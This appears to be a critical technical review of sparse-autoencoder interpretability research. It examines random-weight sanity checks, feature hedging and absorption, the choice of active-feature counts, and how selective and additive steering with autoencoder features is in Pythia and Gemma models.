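A score is informative only if a featurizer that has learned little does badly on it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with some parts fixed at random values or kept close to them. In the frozen-decoder version, the feature directions stay random and only the encoder learns. In the frozen-encoder version, the weights that detect features stay random, while their thresholds and the decoder learn. The soft-frozen version lets each decoder direction move, but keeps its cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or above.

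These results are for one type of autoencoder on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Causal editing is the RAVEL test, which changes one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, and checks whether the others stay the same.

| Version | Variance explained | Probe on one feature | Probe on five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
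| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model describe features and predict from the descriptions when they would be active. On this test of interpretability, the baselines scored 0.87 and fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90. They conclude that the baselines match trained autoencoders and that current tests are not enough to show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features.

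"Match" overstates some of these results. No single baseline came close on every test. Among the baselines, the frozen decoder was best at one-feature probing and the soft-frozen decoder was best at editing. Across layers and models, fully trained autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for one-feature probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing, even with only three training runs each.

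The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than it sounds, because its directions still have a lot of room to learn. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with almost any other direction, whereas random directions in a space with 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Still, raising the minimum cosine with the starting point to 0.95, which reduces the 0.6 to about 0.3, lowered the editing score only from 0.73 to 0.68.

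Chanin tried a stricter control, an autoencoder with entirely random weights and the same sparsity as a trained one. It scored well below the trained one on all six tests, so the tests do respond to training. But in sparse probing it was 74% accurate, compared with 86% for the trained autoencoder and 50% for guessing. Random features were therefore enough to get about two thirds of the trained autoencoder's improvement over guessing. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will separate the classes fairly well by chance.

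Good reconstruction is not strong evidence that an autoencoder has separated the concepts either. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Four kinds of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions, almost all of them common. The fourth, a Top-K autoencoder, recovered 43%. The concepts in this simulation were independent, so correlation cannot have caused the failures. The high reconstruction figures in the four-concept experiment therefore don't show that those autoencoders found the right concepts.

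In another control, Chanin kept a trained encoder intact but shuffled the decoder, so that each feature kept its activations but received another feature's direction. The sparse probing and interpretability scores stayed the same within noise, while the causal editing score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. Mueller and colleagues calculate the MCC and DCI-ES scores from feature activations alone, so shuffling the decoder would not change these scores either. An autoencoder could therefore have perfect values for all of these scores and still change the wrong concept when someone steers with its features.

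## Does the mixing come from the model or from the autoencoder?

An autoencoder feature may respond to both positive sentiment and science because the language model itself uses overlapping directions for the two concepts, in which case the feature is a fair description of the model. Alternatively, the model may represent the concepts separately, and the autoencoder may have combined them because this lowered its training loss.

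The four-concept experiment partly answers the question. Mueller and colleagues froze the language model, so any drop in the scores as the correlation rose must have come from the featurizers.

It is harder to tell whether the model or the autoencoder causes the mixing that occurs even when the correlation is zero. The accurate linear probes show only that the model had not merged the concepts completely. If the noise is low, a trained probe can correct for most of the overlap between two directions.

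### How models store concepts that occur together

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to compress a list of concept values into fewer dimensions and then rebuild it. If two concepts always appeared together, the networks stored them in perpendicular directions when there was room. With less room, the two directions ended up side by side. With even less, the network kept only their sum, (a + b)/√2, and lost the difference between them. Concepts that never appeared together tended to get opposite directions.

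A model can save space efficiently by keeping only the sum of two correlated concepts. If each concept has variance 1 and their correlation is ρ, the sum carries (1 + ρ)/2 of the total variance, which is 95% at ρ = 0.9. But no probe could tell the concepts apart from the sum alone, so the models in the four-concept experiment cannot have kept only the sum of sentiment and domain.

These networks saw artificial data. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained similar ones to compress lists of which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage of Wikipedia text. The network rebuilds the value of word i as

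f̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ)

where w is a word's direction and the sum runs over all other words. This sum is the interference from overlapping directions, which researchers had mostly regarded as noise. Prieto and colleagues found that it can help. If "December" and "Christmas" overlap, the presence of "December" raises the estimate for "Christmas", and this is usually right because the words often occur together. The network could hardly rebuild "Beatles" when it was the only word in the list, but other words improved the result in 81% of the passages that contained it.

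Words with related meanings formed clear clusters in a network with 200 dimensions and weaker ones in a network with 800. The clusters returned in larger networks when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is also common in training language models. Correlations in ordinary text could therefore lead a language model to store related concepts in overlapping directions, although Prieto and colleagues stress that their setup is much simpler than a language model.

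Removing a correlation from the training text might not remove the overlap. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) found that geometric patterns among words persisted despite large changes in how often those words occurred together. It attributed this to the many other words that carry the same pattern.

There is some evidence of such overlap in real language models. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, computed directions for 28 scales, such as kind–cruel, from the vectors that Gemma-3 models assign to tokens before the first layer. They then moved individual words along one scale and asked the model about the others. Moving "winter" toward "beautiful" also made the model associate it more with kindness. In general, the side effect on another scale was proportional to the cosine between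 the two scales' directions. The experiment didn't use an autoencoder, so the mixing cannot have come from one.

However, Kozlowski and colleagues computed each direction as an average difference between antonyms, such as "kind" and "cruel". Those two words also differ in how pleasant they are, so some of the overlap may come from the choice of words.

Less closely related concepts seem to overlap less. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) found that in Qwen-3-4B, most directions for pairs of languages were nearly perpendicular to each other if the pairs had no language in common. The exceptions mostly involved related languages. These angles were measured after rescaling the space, which removes some shared variation. Kozlowski and colleagues argue that such variation can be meaningful, and in their data a similar rescaling reduced agreement with human ratings by about 20%.

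The model is thus a plausible source of mixing for concepts with related meanings, such as the opinions of food and service in Klein's restaurant reviews, but a less likely source for sentiment and domain. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that one needs evidence about how the model itself represents the concepts before calling a merged feature an error.

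### How one feature comes to hold two concepts

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studies a case in which the model cannot cause the mixing. Two concepts, called positive and science here, have perpendicular directions a and b of length 1. Each activation is the sum of the directions of the concepts that are present. The autoencoder has only one feature, so it can either represent one concept and ignore the other or blend the two.

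In one of their examples, 30% of texts are positive and not about science, 10% are both, and the remaining 60% are neither. Suppose the feature uses the same direction to read activations and to rebuild them:

l = cos θ · a + sin θ · b

At θ = 0 the feature is purely positive sentiment. The rebuilt activation is (l·h)l, and its squared error is ‖h‖² − (l·h)². This gives

error on positive texts about other subjects = 1 − cos²θ = sin²θ

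error on positive science texts = 2 − (cos θ + sin θ)² = 1 − sin 2θ

average loss = 0.3 sin²θ + 0.1(1 − sin 2θ)

The pure feature has a loss of 0.1, all of it from the missing science direction. The lowest loss is about 0.07, at an angle of 17°, where the feature contains 0.3 times as much science as positive sentiment. This blend adds an error of 0.08 on the positive texts about other subjects, but it reduces the error on the positive science texts from 1 to 0.45. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so many small errors add up to less loss than a few large ones. Chanin and colleagues call this effect "feature hedging".

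They also trained one-feature autoencoders on four kinds of data, with positive texts making up a quarter of each dataset. The correlations in this table follow from their probabilities.

| Relation | Science among positive texts | Science among other texts | Correlation | What the feature learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | 0 | Positive only |
| Hierarchical | 20% | 0% | 0.40 | Positive, plus about a quarter as much science |
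| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | 0.13 | Positive plus some science, unless the sparsity penalty was high |
| Anti-correlated | 10% | 20% | −0.11 | Positive minus some science |

A simple calculation explains the signs. If the feature is active on exactly the positive texts, the decoder direction with the lowest squared error is the average activation of those texts minus the average of the others:

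a + [P(science | positive) − P(science | not positive)] b

The coefficient of b is 0, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1 in the four cases. This is the difference-in-means vector again, so an autoencoder with too few features can pick up the same leakage as that method without seeing any labels. Even a weak correlation of 0.13 was enough to cause this.

A high sparsity penalty helped only in the positively correlated case, where blending increases the penalty by making the feature active on science texts that are not positive. The hierarchical case has no such texts. In the anti-correlated case, the feature contains a negative amount of science, which does not activate it on any additional texts.

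When Chanin and colleagues gave the autoencoder a second feature, it separated the positively correlated and anti-correlated concepts correctly. But nobody knows how many concepts a real language model represents, and even very wide autoencoders seem to miss some. To look for hedging in Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder, added 64 new features and continued training. For comparison, they also continued training the original without the new features. If an old feature had contained part of a concept that now had its own feature, that part should disappear from the old feature. The hedging degree measures how far the old decoder directions changed along the new ones, minus the change along 64 random directions.

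The autoencoders tested had between 128 and 65,536 features. The hedging degree was much higher in narrow autoencoders, especially those with 4,096 features or fewer, and it fell as width increased but never reached zero. In one case, a single added feature responded to CSS stylesheets in web pages. The existing feature that changed most along the new feature's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for linking stylesheets. This fits the theory, but the measure cannot show whether the model itself stores the two concepts in perpendicular directions.

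### Why a wider autoencoder is not a complete solution

Wider autoencoders are more prone to another problem, feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of the work of a general one. Shi and colleagues give a derivation that also works for the example above, in which science occurs only in positive texts. An autoencoder with two features could use a and b as its decoder directions. On positive science texts both features would then be active with a value of 1. It could instead switch off the positive feature on those texts and change the science feature's decoder direction to a + b. Both solutions rebuild every activation perfectly, but the sparsity penalty differs:

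separate features: 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5

absorption: 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.4

Absorption still has a lower loss, 0.44, if all decoder directions must have length 1. With absorption, the positive feature fails to activate on every positive science text, and steering with the science feature adds as much positive sentiment as science.

*A is for Absorption* (2024) reports an example of absorption in Gemma-2-2B. One feature responded to words beginning with "s", but not to "short", which had its own feature. Shi and colleagues describe a test in which switching off the "short" feature lowered the model's score for the correct first letter, relative to other letters, by more than 6, while no other feature changed it by as much as 0.5. Across many autoencoders, average absorption rates reached about 35% and were higher in wider and sparser autoencoders. These rates cover only first letters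 and depend on thresholds set by hand.

Absorption does not require a strict hierarchy. *A is for Absorption* also simulates a case where the specific concept appears without the general one 5% of the time. The general feature still became noticeably weaker when both concepts were present. Similarly, 5% of science texts were not positive in the earlier dataset with a correlation of 0.9 between sentiment and science.

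Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, uses "absorption" for a related case, in which a shared direction such as "fruit" replaces separate ones for apple, banana and pear. Suppose k of these concepts are present, each made up of the shared direction and a part of its own with length α. If every active feature costs λ, separate features cost λk. A single shared feature costs λ plus a reconstruction error of α²k, so it is cheaper when

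λ > α²k/(k − 1)

Zhang used autoencoders for Pythia-160M to test the ordering that this formula predicts. Its partial correlation with the measured gap between general and specific decoder directions was −0.68 in layer 6 and −0.93 in layer 11.

Hedging and absorption have different causes and respond to width in opposite ways:

| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Reconstruction loss | Sparsity penalty |
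| Typical condition | Any correlation, too few features | One concept (nearly) always implies the other |
| Effect of more width | Less | More |
| Where the mixing appears | Encoder and decoder alike | Encoder and decoder differ |

Matryoshka autoencoders discourage absorption but can worsen hedging. Their training loss includes the error when a small group of features reconstructs the activation on its own, the error for a larger group that contains the first, and so on. Absorption would increase the loss of the small groups, because it leaves a general feature inactive on some inputs where it should fire. But each small group is in effect a narrow autoencoder, so it is prone to hedging.

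Chanin and colleagues tried to balance hedging against absorption by giving the small groups less weight in the loss. Hedging adds a positive amount of the specific concept to the general feature's encoder and absorption adds a negative amount, so the two can cancel out. In a simulation with one general and three specific concepts, a weight of 0.25 gave nearly perfect features. On Gemma-2-2B, moderately reducing the weight also improved sparse probing, but Chanin and colleagues do not expect one setting to work for every feature.

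### What happens if too few features can be active?

An autoencoder can have enough features in total but be limited to too few active ones on a particular text. If a text is both positive and about science but only one feature can be active, the choice is the same as in the one-feature example. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested this with autoencoders that fix the average number of active features, known as L0.

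The smallest simulation had five perpendicular concepts, with two present on average. The first concept was positively correlated with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. With an L0 of 2, the autoencoder recovered all five. With an L0 of 1.8, the features for the other four concepts each took on some of the first, even though training started from the correct solution. When the correlations were negative, they took on a negative amount of it instead. The features for those four concepts did not mix with one another.

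By this rule, an autoencoder with too low an L0 would add some positive sentiment to a science feature if the two often occur together. It would also subtract some fantasy, because a sentence in the four-concept dataset cannot belong to both domains.

A larger simulation had 50 concepts, with 11 present on average. At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had a squared error of 2.73, while one built from the true directions had an error of 4.88, so choosing between them by reconstruction error would have favored the wrong one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that if L0 is too low, the correct solution is not a local minimum of the loss, so training moves away from it.

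Setting L0 too high also caused mixing, but many features were still correct at an L0 of 18, while every feature was affected at 5. Training reached the correct solution when L0 started too high and was lowered to 11, but many features stayed wrong when it started too low and was raised.

For autoencoders with 32,768 features on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, sparse probing worked best at an L0 of around 200. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest checking the average absolute cosine between decoder directions, which increases sharply when L0 is too low. In Gemma this average was almost flat over a wide range of L0 values, so the check is better for ruling out values that are too low than for finding the best one. It also works best if the model's own directions are nearly perpendicular, and those for closely related concepts may not be.

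The right L0 for the four-concept dataset is unknown. Its Top-K autoencoders used 128 active features, which might be too few for ordinary text but too many for short sentences generated from a small grammar.

### A test where every concept is a direction

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates activations from 16,384 known directions in a space of 768 dimensions. Every concept in this data is a direction, which may not be true of language models, so an autoencoder's failures here can't be blamed on the linear representation hypothesis being false. Some concepts are much more common than others, many are correlated, and about two thirds belong to hierarchies in which a specific concept can appear only with a more general one. On average, 34 concepts are present at a time.

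They trained five kinds of autoencoder with 4,096 features each and treated every feature as a detector for the concept whose direction it matched best. They scored each detector by F1, which combines precision (how often the concept is present when the feature is active) with recall (how often the feature is active when the concept is present). The best autoencoders, called matryoshka autoencoders, reached about 0.88. Logistic-regression probes for the 4,096 most common concepts averaged 0.97, so a linear method could read these concepts from the model's representations.

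Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is the design and training of autoencoders rather than the representation hypothesis. This is clearly right for their artificial data, but it does not show that real language models store all concepts as directions. In real models, the autoencoder could be flawed and some concepts could also not be stored as directions.

Correlation also explains only a small part of the gap. Strengthening the correlations lowered F1 slightly but raised the share of variance that the autoencoders reconstructed. The autoencoders had only a quarter as many features as there were concepts, which encourages hedging even when correlations are weak. Hierarchies and thousands of overlapping directions made their task harder still. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose the narrow width because they believe that real autoencoders are always too narrow as well.

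### Does this explain why concepts are split over many features?

The main problem in the four-concept experiment was that each concept value was spread over about ten features, whereas hedging puts several concepts into one feature. The experiment's Top-K autoencoders had thousands of features for sentences that vary in only a few ways, so a shortage of features is an unlikely explanation.

Absorption is a better candidate. In the grammar, a word such as "celebrates" appears only in positive sentences, so a feature for that word could activate in place of a general positive feature whenever the word occurs. A probe for positive sentiment would then need the general feature plus a separate feature for each such word. This could happen even if sentiment and domain were uncorrelated.

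It could also explain how disentanglement scores can be high even when steering directions are mixed. In the two-feature example, the science feature is active on all science texts and no others, so its activations show no mixing. The mixture appears only in its decoder direction, a + b, which those scores don't measure.

The training loss can favour splitting even without a hierarchy. Shi and colleagues describe a simulation by Makelov and colleagues in which the data came from two overlapping clusters. A random set of 1,000 features had a lower combined reconstruction and sparsity loss than the best set of two, over a wide range of penalties. In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues also found a yes-or-no property, the position of a name in a sentence, spread over at least ten features, each active on a small set of sentences with no obvious common meaning.

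Splitting might still reflect real structure in the model if the separate features have different effects on later layers. Shi and colleagues found no study that establishes this for the GPT-2 features.

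## Does steering one concept leave the others alone?

The disentanglement scores depend only on when features are active, so they don't measure what changes when someone steers with a feature. Mueller and colleagues therefore also steered their two language models with one feature at a time and measured the effect on all 11 concept values.

### How the steering worked

For each concept value, Mueller and colleagues selected one feature, set it to five times its highest value on the training data, and added back the reconstruction error. With the ReLU, Top-K and SpADE autoencoders, they changed the activations at the middle layer (layer 3 in Pythia-70M and layer 13 in Gemma-2-2B), and the remaining layers then processed the changed activations. They applied the SSAE's change at the final layer.

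Mueller and colleagues measured the effects of steering with four probes, one for each concept, trained on the model's final layer. They chose this layer because it predicts what the model will write better than the middle layer does. Each probe gives every value of its concept a logit, a score that rises by 1 when the odds of that value grow by a factor of about 2.7. The effect of steering is the change in this logit.

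Perfect steering with the science feature would raise the logit for science, lower those for the other three domains, and leave the seven values of voice, tense and sentiment where they were. Two scores summarise how far the results depart from this ideal. If Δᵢⱼ is the change in value j after steering with the feature selected for value i, then

selectivity of feature i = |Δᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Δᵢⱼ|

independence of concept value i = |Δᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Δⱼᵢ|

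Both sums leave out values of the same concept, since a text that becomes more positive should also become less negative.

A feature is selective if it changes its own concept much more than others, but that concept has low independence if other features also change it. Suppose the positive feature changes positive sentiment by 4, and science and past tense by 0.5 each. With only these three values, its selectivity is 4. If the science and past-tense features also change positive sentiment by 4 each, the independence of positive sentiment is only 0.5. Steering with the positive feature would then have little effect on science or past tense, but steering towards either of those would still change the sentiment.

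Neither score has an upper limit, so reference points help. A feature that changed every value equally would score 1/8 if it stood for a sentiment, 1/7 for a domain and 1/9 for a voice or tense, where the denominator is the number of values that belong to other concepts. The average over all 11 features would be 0.13. A sentiment feature that changed each of the eight values of other concepts by a tenth as much as its own would score 1.25.

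### Most features changed several concepts

These are the mean scores from the December 2025 version of the study, with the best single score in brackets.

| Model and autoencoder | Selectivity, ρ = 0.1 | Selectivity, ρ = 0.9 | Independence, ρ = 0.1 | Independence, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, ReLU | 0.30 (0.89) | 0.30 (0.89) | 0.31 (0.48) | 0.30 (0.50) |
| Pythia, Top-K | 0.27 (0.74) | 0.30 (0.61) | 0.29 (0.76) | 0.36 (1.00) |
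| Pythia, SSAE | 0.33 (0.85) | 0.62 (2.74) | 0.28 (0.76) | 0.42 (1.41) |
| Gemma, ReLU | 0.25 (1.16) | 0.25 (1.06) | 0.21 (0.47) | 0.23 (0.62) |
| Gemma, Top-K | 0.25 (1.21) | 0.32 (1.01) | 0.21 (0.75) | 0.33 (0.76) |
| Gemma, SSAE | 0.30 (0.75) | 0.25 (0.98) | 0.22 (0.29) | 0.21 (0.51) |

Steering raised the target values, but it also changed many others. The median of the twelve mean selectivities is 0.30, which means that the side effects of a feature with this score add up to 3.3 times its effect on the target. For a sentiment feature, they average 0.42 times the target effect for each of the eight values of voice, tense and domain. Steering that raised the logit for positive sentiment by 5 would typically change the logit for past tense or fantasy by about 2, which multiplies or divides the odds by about eight.

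Selectivity also varies widely between features, which the means don't show. With the ReLU autoencoder on Gemma at ρ = 0.1, the best feature had a selectivity of 1.16, so the other ten must have averaged about 0.16, barely better than changing every value equally. Mueller and colleagues take the high maximum scores as a sign that the autoencoders recovered at least one concept selectively. This is generous for most rows of the table, since even at 1.16 the side effects add up to 86% of the target effect. Only the best SSAE feature on Pythia, at 2.74, comes close to what most people would call selective.

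It is somewhat unclear how to read these figures, because Mueller and colleagues describe the effects as changes in logits, but their formulas for the two scores use log probabilities, which behave differently under strong steering. If positive sentiment starts with a probability of one third, its log probability can rise by at most 1.1, whereas that of past tense can fall without limit. Scores based on log probabilities would therefore tend to make features look less selective than they are. The main finding doesn't depend on the formula, however, because the side effects also appear in the heatmaps of individual logit changes, which have a row for each steered value and a column for each measured one.

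### Correlated training data made little difference

Raising the correlation between science and positive sentiment in the autoencoders' training data did not consistently lower the scores. Between ρ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, seven of the twelve means rose, three fell and two stayed the same. The largest drop was 0.05.

These means would hardly change, however, if the higher correlation affected only the science and positive sentiment features. Suppose every feature had a selectivity of 0.30, and the higher correlation then made each of these two features change the other's concept as much as its own. The mean over all 11 features would fall by less than 0.01. The heatmaps are better evidence because they show each pair of values separately, and Mueller and colleagues report that their pattern did not change much either. Correlations in the autoencoders' training data are therefore unlikely to be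 the main cause of the side effects.

Correlations in the language models' own training data could still be a cause, because Mueller and colleagues did not vary them. Varying them would require training several language models on texts that differ only in how often certain concepts occur together.

The first version of the study also repeated the steering with past tense and passive voice as the correlated pair. Results for the ReLU and SpADE autoencoders were similar to before, but steering with Top-K features became much more likely to lower the values of other concepts. Mueller and colleagues point out that these decreases would make sense for concepts that exclude each other, but not for independent ones.

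### Did they steer with the wrong features?

Someone who wants to steer a model towards science has to choose a feature from among thousands. The feature whose activity correlates most strongly with science texts, though an obvious choice, may detect science in the input without making the model write about it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that features seldom do both well.

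They first listed the 20 tokens that each feature's decoder direction would promote most if it went straight to the model's output step. A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they gave the model a neutral prompt ("In my experience,"), amplified the feature, and measured the increase in the probability of the highest-ranked token from the list, weighted by its rank.

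Arad and colleagues calculated input and output scores for 100 random features in each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Most features had one high score and one of almost zero, or low scores on both. One feature in layer 8 was active on words such as "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was 0.000005. Steering with it had no clear effect until the strength was so high that the model repeated the word "school". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at the right strength led the model to write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

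Arad and colleagues improved the steering scores of sparse autoencoders on AxBench by discarding features with low output scores. Their strictest filter raised the score from 0.29 to 0.55 in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and from 0.39 to 0.47 in layer 31. They report a twofold to threefold improvement, which compares their filtered features with the results Wu and colleagues had published rather than with their own unfiltered features.

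*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that choosing features only by how strongly they are associated with a behaviour is not optimal. Features that pointed in a similar direction to a probe steered about equally well. This fits the earlier finding that autoencoders spread one concept value over about ten features.

But features chosen by their activity can sometimes work for steering. Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to the tags that users had given to Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", according to how often each feature was active in posts with that tag. Their full method also filters features by output score, but even without this filter they call the selected features "surprisingly causal" of their labels. The two results are compatible, because Arad and colleagues sampled features at random, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen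 searched for the best matches to particular labels. The output score is also a narrow measure, since a feature could make a text more scientific through its effect on later layers without promoting any of the 20 tokens on its list.

Mueller and colleagues tested whether the choice of feature explained their results by using two selection methods. In the version published in 2026, they mainly used the feature with the highest correlation. They then repeated the experiment with gradient attribution, which scores each feature by its estimated effect on a final-layer probe for the target value:

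attributionᵢ = fᵢ × ∂(probe logit)/∂fᵢ

This estimates how much the logit would fall if one switched the feature off. Mueller and colleagues averaged the attribution over many sentences and steered with the highest-scoring feature. (The scores in the table above are for features chosen in this way.)

Steering with features chosen by gradient attribution generally changed the logits much more than steering with features chosen by correlation, but selectivity and independence were slightly lower. Mueller and colleagues explain that gradient attribution favours features with a large effect on the target, whatever else they change. The distinction between detecting and controlling features can therefore explain why some steering is weak, but not the side effects in this experiment.

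The choice of layer could matter too. Arad and colleagues found high output scores mostly in the last third of the model, while features in the middle layers tended to score low on both measures. Mueller and colleagues used the middle layer for three of their four kinds of autoencoder. However, these three tended to steer worse on the final layer in pilot experiments, and the fourth, the SSAE, was on the final layer but was not clearly more selective than the others.

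### Was the steering too strong?

Five times the maximum is far outside a feature's normal range, and steering this strongly might disrupt other concepts even if the feature's direction is correct. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) studies how adding larger multiples of a difference-in-means vector affects a language model, and tests its predictions on eleven models. As the strength increased, the target concept usually became more common along an S-shaped curve, while the models got worse at predicting ordinary text. This decline grew with the square of the strength at first and then levelled off.

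It levels off because transformers, the type of network behind these models, rescale activations to a standard size before using them. If the steering vector is large enough, almost nothing else remains after rescaling. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that in the limit, next-token probabilities depend only on the steering vector, not the prompt.

The toy model with sentiment s and domain d shows how this could cause side effects. A positive science text has the activation (1, 1), with a length of 1.41. Setting d to 5 gives (1, 5), with a length of 5.10. Rescaling this to the original length reduces s from 1 to 0.28, so later layers receive a much weaker signal of positive sentiment, even though the steering direction had no sentiment component. The same steering would make a negative text look less negative. Over equal numbers of positive and negative texts, these changes average to zero,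 but their absolute values do not.

Strength cannot explain the SSAE's low selectivity, though. The SSAE steers the same layer that the probes read, so there are no layers in between. If wⱼ is the probe's weight vector for value j, vᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is the feature's original value and mᵢ is its maximum on the training data, then the change in the logit is

Δᵢⱼ = (5mᵢ − fᵢ)(wⱼ·vᵢ)

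The first factor is the same for every j, so dividing the target effect by the side effects cancels it out. Steering half as strongly would give the same selectivity if measured in logits. Yet at ρ = 0.1 the SSAE had mean selectivities of only 0.33 and 0.30, not much higher than those of the autoencoders in the middle layer. The formula also rules out later layers as the cause of the SSAE's side effects, which must come from the steering directions, the probes or both.

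A different strength might have given better results for the other autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen expected the best strength to vary between features and chose it separately for each one, whereas Mueller and colleagues used the same multiple of the maximum for all of them. Testing only one strength can also give a misleading impression of what a feature does. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) examined features that were most active when a chatbot was explaining that it is an AI. Steering with these features could also produce a quite different style, contemplative in a Qwen model and with a collective "we" in Gemma-2-2B.

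### Do the probes reflect what the model writes?

All the scores so far come from probes, which could themselves mix concepts. Mueller and colleagues checked that each final-layer probe classified its own concept accurately and performed at chance on the others. They conclude that the side effects more likely come from the autoencoders than from the probes.

However, the earlier probe with output s + 0.5d would pass this check, and steering a text towards science would change the probe's output even if the sentiment stayed the same. Training on balanced data does not rule out such a probe.

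In the SSAE formula, steering concept i has a side effect on concept j proportional to wⱼ·vᵢ. This product can be large because the steering direction contains some of concept j or because the probe for j responds to concept i. Mueller and colleagues' dataset could be used to test the probes directly, by comparing unsteered sentences that differ only in domain and measuring how far the sentiment logit moves. If it moves much less than 0.4 times as far as it does when the sentiment changes, the probes are not the main cause of the side effects. The earlier linear discriminant model suggests that this is likely, because it predicts little leakage for balanced data with low noise, unless the concepts' directions overlap strongly.

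Even an accurate probe shows only what can be read from the activation. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites earlier work in which researchers removed the information a probe had found and measured how the model's behaviour changed. The probe's performance did not necessarily correlate with how much the information mattered for the task. The final layer reduces this problem, because only a rescaling step and one matrix separate it from the next-token probabilities. But a change in the logit for past tense could be too small, or in the wrong direction, to change which words the model chooses.

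Mueller and colleagues also show how Gemma-2-2B continued "Once upon a time," with and without a Top-K feature steering it towards science. Without steering, the model told a story about buying a box of pencils. With a feature learned from uncorrelated training data, it wrote about a little girl "born with a rare genetic disorder" and explained congenital heart disease. With a feature learned from data in which science and positive sentiment always occurred together, it wrote about "a brave little girl" with a hole in her heart.

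Mueller and colleagues say that features trained at a correlation of 1 tended to change several concepts in the text, while features trained on uncorrelated data generally had the expected effect. "Brave" may be an example of added positive sentiment, but it is only one word. The text from the uncorrelated feature also changed in sentiment, since a story about a serious illness is more negative than one about pencils. It is hard to write about medicine without changing the sentiment, so some side effects may reflect how topics and sentiment go together in language.

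The examples from Pythia-70M are even harder to interpret. Without steering, the model repeated "the one who is the one". When steered with a positive feature from uncorrelated data, it repeated "of the process". With the feature trained at a correlation of 1, it wrote a coherent sentence about a "high-fidelity material" in an air-conditioning system, which sounds more technical than positive. Because such a small model writes so poorly, probes may be the only practical way to measure its sentiment or tense.

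### Do the effects of two features add up?

Mueller and colleagues also tested whether the effect of steering with two features is the sum of their separate effects. They call this property disjointness, but "additivity" is clearer. For a target value such as science, they measured the change in its logit when they steered with the science feature, with the positive feature and with both. The features are additive if

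Δ(both) = Δ(science feature) + Δ(positive feature)

The researchers expected the separate effects to add up to the joint effect at low correlations but not at higher ones. The effects added up almost perfectly at correlations of both 0.1 and 0.9. In the version published in 2026, their sum predicted the joint effect with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00. In the first version, which used gradient attribution, all values were in the same range except for the ReLU autoencoder's science results on Gemma, which were 0.93 and 0.94.

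Steering can be additive without being selective. Suppose the positive feature changes sentiment by 1 and domain by 0.5, and the science feature changes sentiment by 0.5 and domain by 1. Steering with both changes each concept by 1.5, exactly the sum of the separate effects, even though each feature changes the other concept half as much as its own. If a sentiment feature had side effects of this size on all eight values of the other concepts, its selectivity would be 0.25, as low as any mean selectivity in the table.

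Additivity does not show that the features act on separate parts of the activation space either. If two features had identical directions and each raised sentiment and domain by 1, steering them together would raise both by 2, and the features would pass the test. In general, any two directions pass if everything after the intervention is linear. Mueller and colleagues originally interpreted their result as evidence that the features affect non-overlapping subspaces. In the abstract of the published version, they more accurately report "a near absence of interaction effects", but they still refer to features that "operate in separate spaces".

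The SSAE's R² was 1.00 in every case in the first version, and the design of the experiment guaranteed this result. Steering with two features adds two vectors to the final layer, and a linear probe's response to the sum of two vectors is always the sum of its responses to each.

The test is more informative for autoencoders in the middle layer, because the later layers are not linear. Mueller and colleagues cite the ReLU autoencoder's lower values as evidence that additivity is not automatic. But strong steering makes the test easier to pass. The model's skip connections carry the steering vector directly to the final layer, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that the later layers' response to it stays within a fixed range, however strong the steering is. Stronger steering therefore makes the directly carried vector a larger share of the final activation. If the probes read this activation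 before its last rescaling, the effects become more nearly additive regardless of what the later layers do.

R² can also be high despite noticeable interactions. Mueller and colleagues varied the steering strength in this part of the experiment, which spreads out the effects. If the predicted effects were spread evenly between 0 and 20 and each was wrong by 0.5, R² would still be 0.99. An error of 0.5 is small compared with a target effect of 20, but it could be as large as some side effects.

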